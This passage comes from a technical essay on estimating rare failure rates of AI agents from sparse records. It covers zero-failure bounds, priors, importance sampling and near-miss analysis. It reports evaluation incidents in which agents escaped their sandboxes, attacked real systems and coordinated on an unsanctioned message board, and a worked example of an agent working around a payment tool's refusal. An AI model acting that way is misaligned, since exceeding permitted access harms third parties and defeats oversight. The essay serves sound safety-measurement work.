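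The paper's risk measure has a related weakness. It multiplies the uncertainty of the filtered belief by a factor for how much the belief has just changed and by the size of recent large losses. If the belief has no uncertainty, the measure is zero, even if the belief is wrong. The measure would therefore miss a confident but wrong agent, which Dixon acknowledges can be very risky.

An operator can avoid guessing η by testing the language model like any other judge. Suppose the model raises a concern in 40% of the conversations where people later find a misunderstanding, and in 2% of the others. A concern then multiplies the odds of a misunderstanding by 20, which raises the probability from 10% to 69%, whatever figure the model gave. Measuring the 40% rate takes perhaps a hundred conversations with known misunderstandings, which an operator can collect much sooner than a hundred unauthorised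 refunds.

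## What few or no observed failures can show

Suppose an operator correctly labels all of the refund agent's last 3,000 runs and finds no unauthorised refunds. The observed failure rate is zero, but agents with quite different true failure rates could have produced the same record. The operator can calculate which true rates are implausible given the record, provided the runs are independent and resemble the runs the claim covers.

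### The three-over-n rule

If an agent fails in a share p of its runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3.0/n, the limit used earlier. Whatever the agent's true rate, a limit calculated this way is too low at most 5% of the time.

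With one failure in n runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is the rate at which zero or one failure would occur 5% of the time, which is 4.7/n. With two failures, the limit is 6.3/n. If the refund agent fails on run 3,001, its limit rises from 0.10% to 0.16%, and the agent needs about 1,740 more clean runs to bring the limit back to 0.1%.

| Upper limit to support | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure | Time for the clean runs at 1,000 a month |
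|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 3 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 2.5 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 474,000 | 25 years |

A good agent can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has a 22% chance of completing the required runs without a failure, and at a tenth of the limit it has a 74% chance. To pass 95% of the time, its failure rate would have to be nearly 60 times lower than the limit the operator wants to claim.

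### How much depends on the prior

The limit of 3.0/n needs no prior, but it does not give the probability that the true rate is below it. The operator needs Bayes' rule to calculate that probability. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, about 95% of the posterior lies below 3.0/n after n clean runs.

Another common choice is the Jeffreys prior, a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to one half. It puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%, and it gives equivalent answers whether the operator works with probabilities or odds. Its limit is 1.9/n, or 0.064% after 3,000 clean runs. Statisticians use both priors to represent having no prior information, yet the two limits differ by more than a third. A Beta prior with both parameters at 0.1 would lower the limit to about 0.6/n. Operators can't tell from the clean record which prior is right,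 because all three allow for very low rates and differ mainly in how much weight they give them.

The posterior also gives the chance that the next m runs will be clean. Under the uniform prior, the posterior density after n clean runs is proportional to (1 − p)^n, and averaging (1 − p)^m over it gives

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this probability is about one half. After three months without an unauthorised refund, the operator should therefore put the chance of at least one in the next three months at about 50%. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance is 29%. Someone who finds both figures far too high must believe that the agent is much safer than its record can show, and needs other evidence for that belief.

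### Looking at the record more than once

An operator who keeps a running record may claim a limit on the first day the record supports it. Under the table, claiming a failure rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 runs with no failures, about 4,740 with one, or about 6,300 with two. An agent with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would pass each test on its own only 5% of the time, but it would pass at least one 9.4% of the time if the operator tried all three in turn. If the operator kept testing as the record grew, the agent would eventually pass by chance.

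Checking the results often does no harm if the first failure permanently ends the test. In practice, developers usually fix the agent after a failure and start counting again. Even if the fixes don't lower the failure rate, an agent that fails in 0.1% of runs will produce 2,995 consecutive runs without a failure after about 19,000 runs on average.

A sequentially valid method keeps the chance of a wrong claim below 5% however often the operator checks the results. One such method builds on a test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the operator wants to show that an agent's failure rate is below 0.1%. The operator picks a comparison rate that a good agent might have, such as 0.01%, and starts a score at 1. After each clean run, the operator multiplies the score by 0.9999/0.999, the ratio of the chances of a clean run at the two rates. After each failure, the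 operator divides the score by ten. Once the score reaches 20, the operator may claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

If the true rate is 0.1% or more, the score does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The agent needs about 3,330 clean runs instead of 2,995, or about 5,880 runs if one of them fails.

The upper limit on the failure rate is higher if the operator has not fixed a target in advance. Averaging the score over all comparison rates gives a limit of (3.0 + ln(n + 1))/n, which is 0.12% after 10,000 runs without a failure, instead of 0.03%. A Bayesian credible interval doesn't depend on how often the operator checks the results, but its 95% is an average over the prior and does not protect against a wrong claim about an agent whose failure rate is just above the limit.

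### Conservative Bayesian inference

Since the prior matters so much, an operator might prefer to state only the few beliefs they can defend. In conservative Bayesian inference, the operator then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst result.

Zhao and colleagues applied it to an underwater robot that turns valves. They point out that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the earlier data obsolete. The current design therefore never has a catastrophic failure on record, and a standard estimate based on that record will be too optimistic. The same happens with an agent whose developers change it after every serious failure.

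In the simplest version, an expert states only a probability θ that failure is impossible. The worst prior puts all of the remaining probability, 1 − θ, on a single failure rate. A very low rate would add little risk, while a high one would probably have caused a failure already. The most damaging rate is therefore close to 1/(n + 1), which is high enough to matter but still has a 37% chance of producing a clean record. The average failure rate under the posterior is then at most

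(1 − θ) / (θ(n + 1)) × (1 − 1/(n + 1))^n

or about 0.37(1 − θ)/(θn). After 3,000 clean runs, an operator who was 90% sure that failure was impossible gets 0.0014%, while one who was 10% sure gets 0.11%, about 80 times as much. Under a uniform prior the average is 0.033%, so the "conservative" result can be more optimistic than the standard one. The method is cautious about everything the expert left unsaid, but it takes the stated belief at face value.

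In the robot simulation, the true chance of a catastrophic failure at each step in an unsafe state was 1 in 100,000. With θ at 90%, the estimate after 49 simulated missions was 3.2 in 100,000, about three times the true value, which is an error on the safe side. An operator of a refund agent could justify a high θ if the payment tool blocked every refund without an approval code. The agent's past runs without failure can't justify a high θ, because the formula already counts them.

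### Separate estimates for common and unseen events

Zhao and colleagues' *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* extends this approach to rates per unit of time. In its example, a chain-cleaning robot's attempts to clean fail often enough for the data to correct the range of priors described earlier. Catastrophic damage has never happened, so the paper uses a separate estimator for it that needs only partial priors.

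For that estimator, experts divide the possible rates into bands and give a probability for each band. The program then finds the highest and lowest average rate that any prior matching those probabilities would give after a time t without the event. It finds the highest by putting each band's probability on the single rate in the band that raises the average most, and the lowest by putting the probability on the edges of the bands.

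With only one statement, a probability θ that the rate is below ε, the formula for the upper bound is short:

ε + (1 − θ)/θ × e^(εt − 1)/t

This holds until t reaches 1/ε, after which the bound stays at ε/θ. Suppose the refund agent's operator is 80% sure that fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs fail, and counts runs instead of time. The bound is 0.10% after 100 clean runs and 0.014% after 3,000. It reaches 0.0125% after 10,000 and stays there, even after a million. An exact calculation would give a slightly lower figure, but never one below the 1 in 10,000 that the operator named. For a longer clean record to reduce the bound further, the operator must also state how likely much lower failure rates are.

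With the small random variations in the settings left out, the robot's experts gave a probability of 88% to a damage rate below 10⁻⁸ per unit of time, 10% to the band between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, and 2% to the band above that. After 1,000 units of time without damage, the formula for three bands gives an upper bound of about 8.4 × 10⁻⁶, which is 84 times the level that the experts were 98% sure the rate was below. Almost all of this comes from the 2% given to the highest band, so early in a record the bound depends mainly on the possibility that the experts considered least likely.

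The method also calculates a lower bound, which the robot needs to avoid overestimating its chances of a one-off success. It cleans each chain only once, so a successful cleaning is also an event it has not yet observed there. In the simulated mission, it compared 64 plans at the first chain and half as many at each later one. By the time it was cleaning the sixth and last chain, it had cleaned three, skipped one and found one that needed no cleaning.

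That mission shows that the estimators can guide a robot's decisions, but one simulated run is little evidence of how often the bounds are right. Zhao and colleagues describe the true rates as lying within the intervals, but their theorem guarantees only that the interval contains the average posterior rate for every prior that fits the experts' statements. If the experts are wrong about damage, the true rate can be higher than the upper bound. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that even partial priors can be hard to obtain and that building the Markov model takes expertise.

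### The limits argued in 1993

Engineers had to assess risk from few or no observed failures long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the aviation requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini argue that such a requirement can be reasonable even though nobody can demonstrate that complex software meets it.

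In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a direct test would take. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission means one failure in about ten billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. They note that cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

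Fixing faults during testing improves reliability less and less, because the frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini report that, in tests of a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew only 3.7-fold. A repair can also introduce a new fault. They conclude that the only way to be confident in a repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards without seeing a failure caused by the repair.

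One reply is that most agents don't need to meet aviation standards. Littlewood and Strigini accept that testing can support fairly modest claims, and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 may be enough for a refund agent whose mistakes cost $200. Their argument applies fully only to agents that could cause a catastrophe.

A second reply uses an exception that Butler and Finelli allow. A system that receives inputs rarely but can process them quickly in a test is much easier to assess. By their calculation, testing a system that receives one input a day to the same 10⁻⁹ would take 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Agents are far slower than that, but an operator can run many copies in parallel. At five minutes per run, 1,000 copies would finish 300,000 runs in 25 hours, enough to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Someone would also have to write 300,000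 realistic tasks and judge the results. A judge that wrongly flags just 0.1% of good runs would produce about 300 false alarms.

A third option is to combine safeguards. If the refund agent and a second model that checks its work each miss 1 in 1,000 unauthorised refunds, together they would miss one in a million only if their errors are independent. Butler and Finelli reject the assumption of independence for separately written versions of a program, and argue that no experiment can justify it at very low failure rates. Two language models trained on similar text may well misread the same customer. To show directly that the pair misses fewer than one in a million, the operator would need about three million attempted unauthorised refunds without a miss.

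### When runs are not independent

The formula (1 − p)^n treats every run as a fresh trial. Suppose instead that an operator generates 10,000 test runs from 100 templates, using each template 100 times with different names and amounts. Runs from the same template will tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.1, a standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of runs by

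1 + (100 − 1) × 0.1 = 10.9

The effective sample is then about 917 runs, and the upper limit rises from 0.03% to 0.33%.

A simple case explains most of this increase. Suppose nearly all templates are harmless, but on a few bad ones the agent fails in 10% of runs, which produces a correlation of about 0.1. A hundred runs of a bad template would almost certainly include a failure. Since no run failed, almost certainly none of the 100 tested templates is bad, but by the three-over-n rule up to 3% of the templates in actual use could still be. The agent would then fail in 10% of 3%, or 0.3%, of its runs. Repeating the same 100 templates another thousand times would not change this figure, but using 1,000 templates ten times each would lower the corrected limit to about 0.06%.

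The limit depends on how failure rates are distributed across templates as well as on the correlation. If the rates vary more smoothly, following a Beta distribution with the same correlation of 0.1, the limit for 100 templates is 0.13%. Because the record contains no failures, it can't be used to estimate the correlation, and clustered standard errors, a common way to allow for related test questions, would be zero. The operator has to estimate the correlation from a more frequent outcome, such as abandoned requests, or assume a cautious value.

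Agents can also influence one another directly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

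If the 1,200 agents were independent trials, 700 failures would give a rate of 58%, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 61%. But each agent could read what others had written, so a few agents' decisions may have led to most of the 700 failures. At the other extreme, the whole event counts as one failure in one trial, which rules out only rates below 5%. The narrow interval describes what happened in that evaluation but would be a poor forecast for another group of agents with no message board.

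How an operator should count linked failures depends on the decision it is making. It needs the number of agents that took part in a break-in to estimate the damage, but it should count the break-in only once to estimate how often break-ins start. Links between agents also affect how much a record without failures shows. If 1,000 refund agents avoid one type of fraud because they share a memory that correctly warns about it, they provide much less evidence than 1,000 agents that each recognised the fraud independently.

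### When the tests differ from actual use

Independent test runs can still use tasks that don't match the agent's work in deployment. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody could yet test a program in one environment and use the results to predict its reliability in another. If only the mix of known tasks changes, however, the operator can adjust the calculation.

Suppose the refund agent passes 4,000 tests on simple requests and 1,000 on disputed ones without a failure. Pooling the tests gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3.0/5,000, or 0.06%, which is too low if half of real requests are disputed. In the worst case consistent with these results, only disputed requests can fail, and the limit for them is 3.0/1,000, or 0.3%. Since they make up half of real requests, the limit for actual use is 0.15%.

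If the agent fails on no task of any kind, the general rule for finding the upper limit on its overall failure rate is to divide each kind's share of actual use by its number of test runs, then multiply the largest result by 3.0. The limit is lowest when the tests have the same mix of tasks as actual use. If the tests leave out a kind of task that makes up 1% of use, the limit can't fall below 1% however many runs succeed on the other kinds, because the agent might fail on every task of the missing kind.

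Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) build the operational profile into a fuller Bayesian model, HIP-LLM, in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. HIP-LLM divides tasks into domains, such as law and programming, and then into subdomains, such as Python and C++ programming. Results in one subdomain inform the estimates for others in the same domain. For example, if an LLM has few Python tests but many in C++, its C++ results affect the Python estimate. HIP-LLM treats the domains as independent of each other. The operational profile supplies the weights for combining subdomains into a domain and domains into an overall result.

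HIP-LLM uses a set of priors instead of one, so its result is a band of posterior distributions. It measures reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure, which is often more useful to an operator than a failure rate. For a single type of task and a uniform prior, the earlier formula gives a 75% chance that, after 3,000 runs without a failure, the next 1,000 will all be free of failures too. A set of priors would turn the 75% into a range.

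Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested HIP-LLM on benchmark datasets and report that it describes reliability in more detail than existing methods. Benchmark results can't establish whether its predictions would hold in deployment, where the operator has to measure the operational profile and keep it current. The model also assumes that every task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that agents whose outcomes depend on memory or earlier tool use break this assumption and need a different kind of model. An operator could still apply HIP-LLM to whole runs if the agent starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, but not to the separate steps within a run.

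### Six runs in 141,006

In July 2026, Anthropic reported three attacks on real systems, an example of a very small failure count. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the number of runs examined as 141,006. Live in the Future's *141,006 Test Sessions. 3 Escaped Agents* (2026) divides the three incidents by this number to get a failure rate of 1 in 47,002. But four runs attacked the same company in the first incident, so the three incidents involved six runs.

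An exact 95% interval contains every failure rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or more, and at least a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or fewer.

| What counts as one failure | Number | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incident | 3 | 1 in 47,002 | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000 |
| A run | 6 | 1 in 23,501 | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000 |

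The interval for runs is too narrow because the four runs in the first incident shared a scenario and a target, so they were not independent. The count also omits the fourth incident mentioned earlier, which came from transcripts outside the 141,006. Adding it to the three would require a new denominator.

Live in the Future applies its rate to a hypothetical 100,000 agent sessions a day and gets 777 escapes a year. It warns that ordinary work is less risky than these tests and also uses a rate 100 times lower, but it has no data to support that rate either.

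The observed rate cannot be applied to production because the test conditions were different. The models were instructed to break into a target, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, which it says would have blocked the attacks. The models were also told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. A customer's agent that drafts emails faces none of these conditions. It may face others that the tests left out, so the observed rate is not a safe upper limit for production either.

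Anthropic later recreated some of the conditions in a simulation, using a task that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures also depend on the set-up, because the program running the simulation tried to provoke harmful behaviour, and the models that acted harmfully said they believed the situation was at least partly fake.

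The rate for Mythos 5 in the simulation is about 19,000 times the rate per run in the original review. The two rates measure different things, since most of the 141,006 runs in the review probably never combined an open connection with a target the model couldn't reach. A production rate would depend on how often such situations arise and how often the agent then does something harmful. The simulation provides a rough estimate of only the second, and Anthropic says it does not know how often these situations arise in deployment.

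## Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

A record of 300,000 runs without a failure can support a claim that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 runs, but measuring a rate that low takes many more runs. The relative standard error of an estimated rate is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. To get it down to 10%, an operator needs about 100 failures, which at 1 in 100,000 means ten million runs. At five minutes per run, 1,000 copies of the refund agent would take 35 days to complete them. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.1% of good runs would also raise about 10,000 false alarms.

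Several methods need far fewer runs. Each relies on an assumption in place of most of the missing failure data, so an operator who uses one should also know how its assumption could be wrong.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the operator tests difficult cases more often than they occur in actual use, and then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If P(z) is the share of task z in the operational profile and Q(z) is its share in the tests, the estimated failure rate from N runs is

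(1/N) × the sum of P(z)/Q(z) over the runs that failed

Suppose 1 in 1,000 refund requests comes with a forged receipt, and the agent fails on 1% of these and on nothing else. Its failure rate is then 1 in 100,000. If forged receipts make up half of 20,000 tests, the operator should see about 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/20,000, or 1 in 100,000. The standard error is again 10%, with 500 times fewer runs.

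The estimate is right on average even if the operator picks the wrong difficult cases, as long as the tests can include every task on which the agent might fail. But a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the agent also fails on 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests, which doubles its true failure rate to 2 in 100,000. About 90% of the time, the 10,000 ordinary tests contain no failure and the estimate stays near 1 in 100,000. The rest of the time, they usually contain one failure, which has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 11 in 100,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can make the estimate collapse even when the tests produce plenty of failures.

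The method therefore assumes that the operator knows where most failures occur and how common those tasks are. If 1 in 200 requests had a forged receipt, the true failure rate would be five times the estimate. The operator can check the first assumption by running some tests with the natural mix of tasks, where a failure on an ordinary request would be evidence against it, and can check the second against recent customer records. People must also review every flag, because the judge's false alarms on ordinary requests get the large weight too. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary requests, the estimate would rise about a hundredfold, but there would be only about ten false alarms to rule out.

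### The five-nines study

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used a program to learn where failures occur. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000. They took nine word problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and turned the names, objects and numbers into variables, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. They tested three small models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered a problem several times and failed if the majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied.

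The failures clustered around particular values. In a problem about juggling, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the ratio contained a single cup of water, which the model tended to convert unnecessarily into teaspoons.

To find such values, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method. Starting with all values equally likely, they tested a batch of problems and raised the probability of values that appeared in the failures, using the weights P/Q. They did this ten times, each time moving a tenth of the way towards the new probabilities. Finally, they mixed in between 10% and 50% of the original distribution, which limits the damage from under-coverage because no weight can exceed 10 when 10% is mixed in.

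For Gemini on one template, this method needed 156 times fewer problems than plain sampling to produce an equally narrow 99% interval. For every other combination of model and template, the reduction was 17-fold or less, and in some cases there was none. The 156-fold reduction depended on taking a majority vote over 16 answers, and it almost disappeared with four. Voting removes random mistakes and leaves the systematic ones, which are easier to find. A refund agent doesn't take a vote over 16 attempts before it pays, so its operator should expect a smaller reduction.

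The estimates showed differences between models with similar accuracy. On one template, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen's failure rate of 0.061% was 2.4 times that of gpt-oss-20b.

The study's lowest nonzero estimate was about 1.7 in 10,000, a higher rate than its title suggests. The cross-entropy method can't learn from a batch without failures, so it keeps sampling as before. Kim and colleagues found no failures among about 100,000 problems for nine of the 27 combinations of model and template, and left those combinations out of the comparison. They could check their intervals for the rest because they had already stored 16 to 40 answers to every problem, which gave them a nearly exact failure rate that an operator would not have.

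The method also assumes that failures concentrate on a few values of known variables. An operator can list refund amounts and reasons, but not everything customers might write. If the program's learned probabilities stay close to the original ones even after it has found failures, the failures are probably too spread out for the method to help.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling can also change the model instead of the tasks. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made unsafe versions of language models by adding a vector to their internal activations. They sampled answers from these versions and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The resulting estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer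 answers.

Testing one answer per request is not enough to find rare failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it produced only its most likely answer. When it made 10,000 random attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

The method requires access to the model's parameters, which customers of most commercial models don't have. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers. The weight of a run with many steps is the product of the weights of its steps. If each of 20 steps either doubled or halved the weight, the run's weight could be anywhere from about a millionth to about a million, and a few runs would dominate the estimate.

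The unsafe model must also fail in the same ways as the original. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a related method that blends a model with an unsafe version and extrapolates back to the original. A commenter objected that if the unsafe version tends to produce one insult and the original another, the method would miss the original's insults and underestimate their rate. An operator can check for this by estimating a more common failure with both the unsafe model and plain sampling, then comparing the rates and kinds of failure.

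### Splitting a failure into stages

An operator can also split a rare failure into more common steps. Suppose a careful refund agent fails only if the payment tool refuses a refund, the agent then tries to get around the refusal, and the attempt succeeds. If these steps have probabilities of 1/50, 1/40 and 1/50, each given the one before, the failure rate is

1/50 × 1/40 × 1/50 = 1/100,000

A Markov chain multiplies probabilities along a path in the same way. To get a 10% standard error for the product, the operator needs about 300 successes at each stage. That takes 14,700 runs for each of the first and last stages and 11,700 for the middle one, a total of about 41,000 partial runs instead of ten million. For the middle stage, the operator saves the roughly 300 refusals from the first stage and restarts the agent about 40 times from each. Runs restarted from the same refusal tend to end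 the same way, so the true error is somewhat larger than 10%.

The judge's false alarms matter much less here because only runs that reach the last stage can count as failures. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise the last probability from 2% to about 2.1%.

The product equals the failure rate only if every failure passes through all the stages. If the agent also pays the wrong customer without any refusal in 3 of every 100,000 runs, the true rate is 4 in 100,000, but the estimate is still 1 in 100,000. A single known failure that skipped a stage would disprove the assumption. Twenty known failures that all passed through every stage would support it, but up to 14% of failures could still skip a stage.

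The restarted runs must also resemble natural ones. If the operator writes the refusals by hand, they may lack the insistent customer who pushes the agent into trying a workaround. If the agent tries a workaround after 1 in 40 handwritten refusals but 1 in 10 natural ones, the estimate is four times too low. The operator can check this with plain runs. At the estimated rate, 300 natural refusals should lead to seven or eight workarounds, so seeing 30 would refute the estimate.

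In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate how often small models output a particular token, at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, by moving in stages through the models' internal activations. They generate new activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how good the fit is. Importance sampling over input texts doesn't need a fitted distribution, but for the rarest tokens it often found no text that produced the token and estimated the rate as zero.

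*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate rare failures without fixing the route to failure in advance. The method starts with many unfinished answers of equal weight. At each checkpoint, it groups them by how likely they seem to end in failure, copies answers in the small, risky groups and drops some from the large, safe ones. It adjusts the weights so that each group's total stays the same, and at the end it adds up the weights of the failures to get the estimate. Liu, Didier and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average for any grouping.

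That guarantee has little practical value with a poor grouping. On a task where a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about 1.2 times in 100,000, 91% of the estimates from random grouping were zero. The best grouping used the model's activations early on and a toxicity score later, and it needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. With 14,336 samples, the standard deviation of its estimates was still larger than the rate.

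These experiments used single answers. For an agent whose runs can restart from a saved point, the risk model could supply the grouping, because it gives every state a probability of failure. If those probabilities were wrong, the estimate would be less precise but still right on average.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Some requests are more likely than others to cause a failure, even if none does during testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability p that each test request produces the failure, then extrapolate from the highest values to larger numbers of requests. They assume that −ln p for the riskiest request shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

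Suppose the riskiest of 100 refund requests causes a failure in 0.1% of attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so in 1%. If p is the probability that a request causes a failure in one attempt, then −ln p for the riskiest request has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third each time the number of requests grows tenfold, it will be 3.1 for 10,000 requests and 2.0 for 100,000, so the riskiest of 100,000 requests should cause a failure in about 13% of attempts. Jones and colleagues extrapolate by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores, where a request's score is −ln(−ln p).

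Researchers generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. For four Claude models, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict how risky the riskiest request would be in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Overall, 34% of forecasts were too low.

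An operator usually needs to know the chance of at least one failure across all requests, not the risk from the riskiest single request. Jones and colleagues also forecast that chance from 1,000 requests, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. The forecasts assume that test requests and real ones come from the same source, and the experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000.

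Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later found that the forecasts can be too low on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from a collection of real conversations and measured the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast made from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

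The forecast can be wrong for several reasons. Random noise usually makes it too high, and a tail that isn't straight can push it either way. A rare kind of request that is missing from the tests makes the forecast too low. In one experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts could not have predicted how risky the attacks were.

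Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In that experiment, the training cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. A gentler form cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. They warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer. The trained model is also a new version, so the operator would have to collect new evidence about it.

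Angell and colleagues improved the input to the forecast by estimating the probability of any harmful answer instead of the probability of one fixed sentence. Their forecasts matched the risk on held-out requests well. But they split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests at random, so versions of the same request fell on both sides of the split, and the test is weak evidence of how well the forecasts would work on new kinds of request. For one request, rephrasing alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability of a harmful answer from 0.02% to 45%.

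A harder test leaves out a whole kind of task. The operator of a refund agent could make the forecast from simple requests and compare it with the riskiest disputed requests. If the disputed requests were much riskier than forecast, the operator should not trust the line for kinds of request missing from the tests.

### Near misses and the nuclear precedent

A near miss is an event that would have become a failure if something else had also gone wrong. Nuclear regulators study near misses because damage to a reactor core is too rare for them to estimate its frequency by counting cases. In 1979, the US regulator, the NRC, set up a programme to analyse such events, which it calls accident precursors. The programme began shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

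Staff at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enter the failures that occurred during an event into a risk model of possible accident sequences. The model gives the probability that the event would have led to core damage, which the NRC treats as the event's severity. If that probability is at least one in a million, the event counts as a precursor. Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and the staff screened out 141 and analysed 24 (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

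If safety equipment was out of order but nothing happened that required it, the NRC instead calculates severity as the increase in the probability of core damage over the time the equipment was unavailable.

Both calculations also apply to the refund agent. Suppose a guard blocks 12 unauthorised refunds in 10,000 runs and misses 1 in 100 attempts. On average, about 0.12 unauthorised refunds then get through, a rate of 1.2 per 100,000 runs. The operator can learn from the 12 blocked attempts, even though the chance of seeing an unauthorised refund get through in those runs was only about 12%. If the guard was switched off for 100 runs, the chance of an unauthorised refund during those runs rose from about 0.1% to 11%, even if none occurred.

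The National Academy of Engineering notes that the programme's main aim was to assess the combined risk from all US plants, not the risk from each plant. To adapt an industry-wide rate to one plant, nuclear analysts use the same Bayesian update as for the refund agent. Suppose backup generators across the industry fail to start 1 time in 200, and the analysts give this prior a strength of 200 starts. If one plant's generators failed 3 times in 200 starts, the estimate for that plant is (1 + 3)/(200 + 200), or 1%. An event at that plant that left a generator as the last safeguard would be twice as severe as the industry-wide rate implies. A company with many refund agents could use their combined record as the prior for each one.

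Nuclear engineers know which safeguards stand between a fault and core damage. An agent's operator has to establish which safeguards stand between an agent's error and a serious failure before treating near misses as evidence of a failure rate. As in staged estimation, the failures of concern must first pass through the kinds of near miss that the log records. The log must also capture near misses consistently, because a guard that becomes better at detecting them would report more even if the agent had not changed.

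The chance that the last safeguard fails is the hardest number to establish. If the guard catches all of 300 planted attempts, its miss rate could still be as high as 1%. Natural attempts may be harder to catch than planted ones, because a forged receipt that fools the agent may fool the guard too. If the guard missed one natural attempt in five, about three refunds would have got through alongside the 12 it blocked, 25 times the earlier estimate.

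This chance can also change between versions. A new version might make fewer crude attempts, which the guard recognises, and more subtle ones, which it misses. Near misses would then fall while failures rose. Visible violations were also a poor predictor of hidden ones in the airline tests.

The operator can test the whole calculation against later failures. If the estimated rate of 1.2 in 100,000 is right, the next 100,000 runs should contain about one unauthorised refund. Five or more would have less than a 1% chance, so seeing that many would be grounds to reject the estimate. Seeing none would be little evidence either way, because that would happen 30% of the time even if the estimate were right.

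### Failures that nobody has defined

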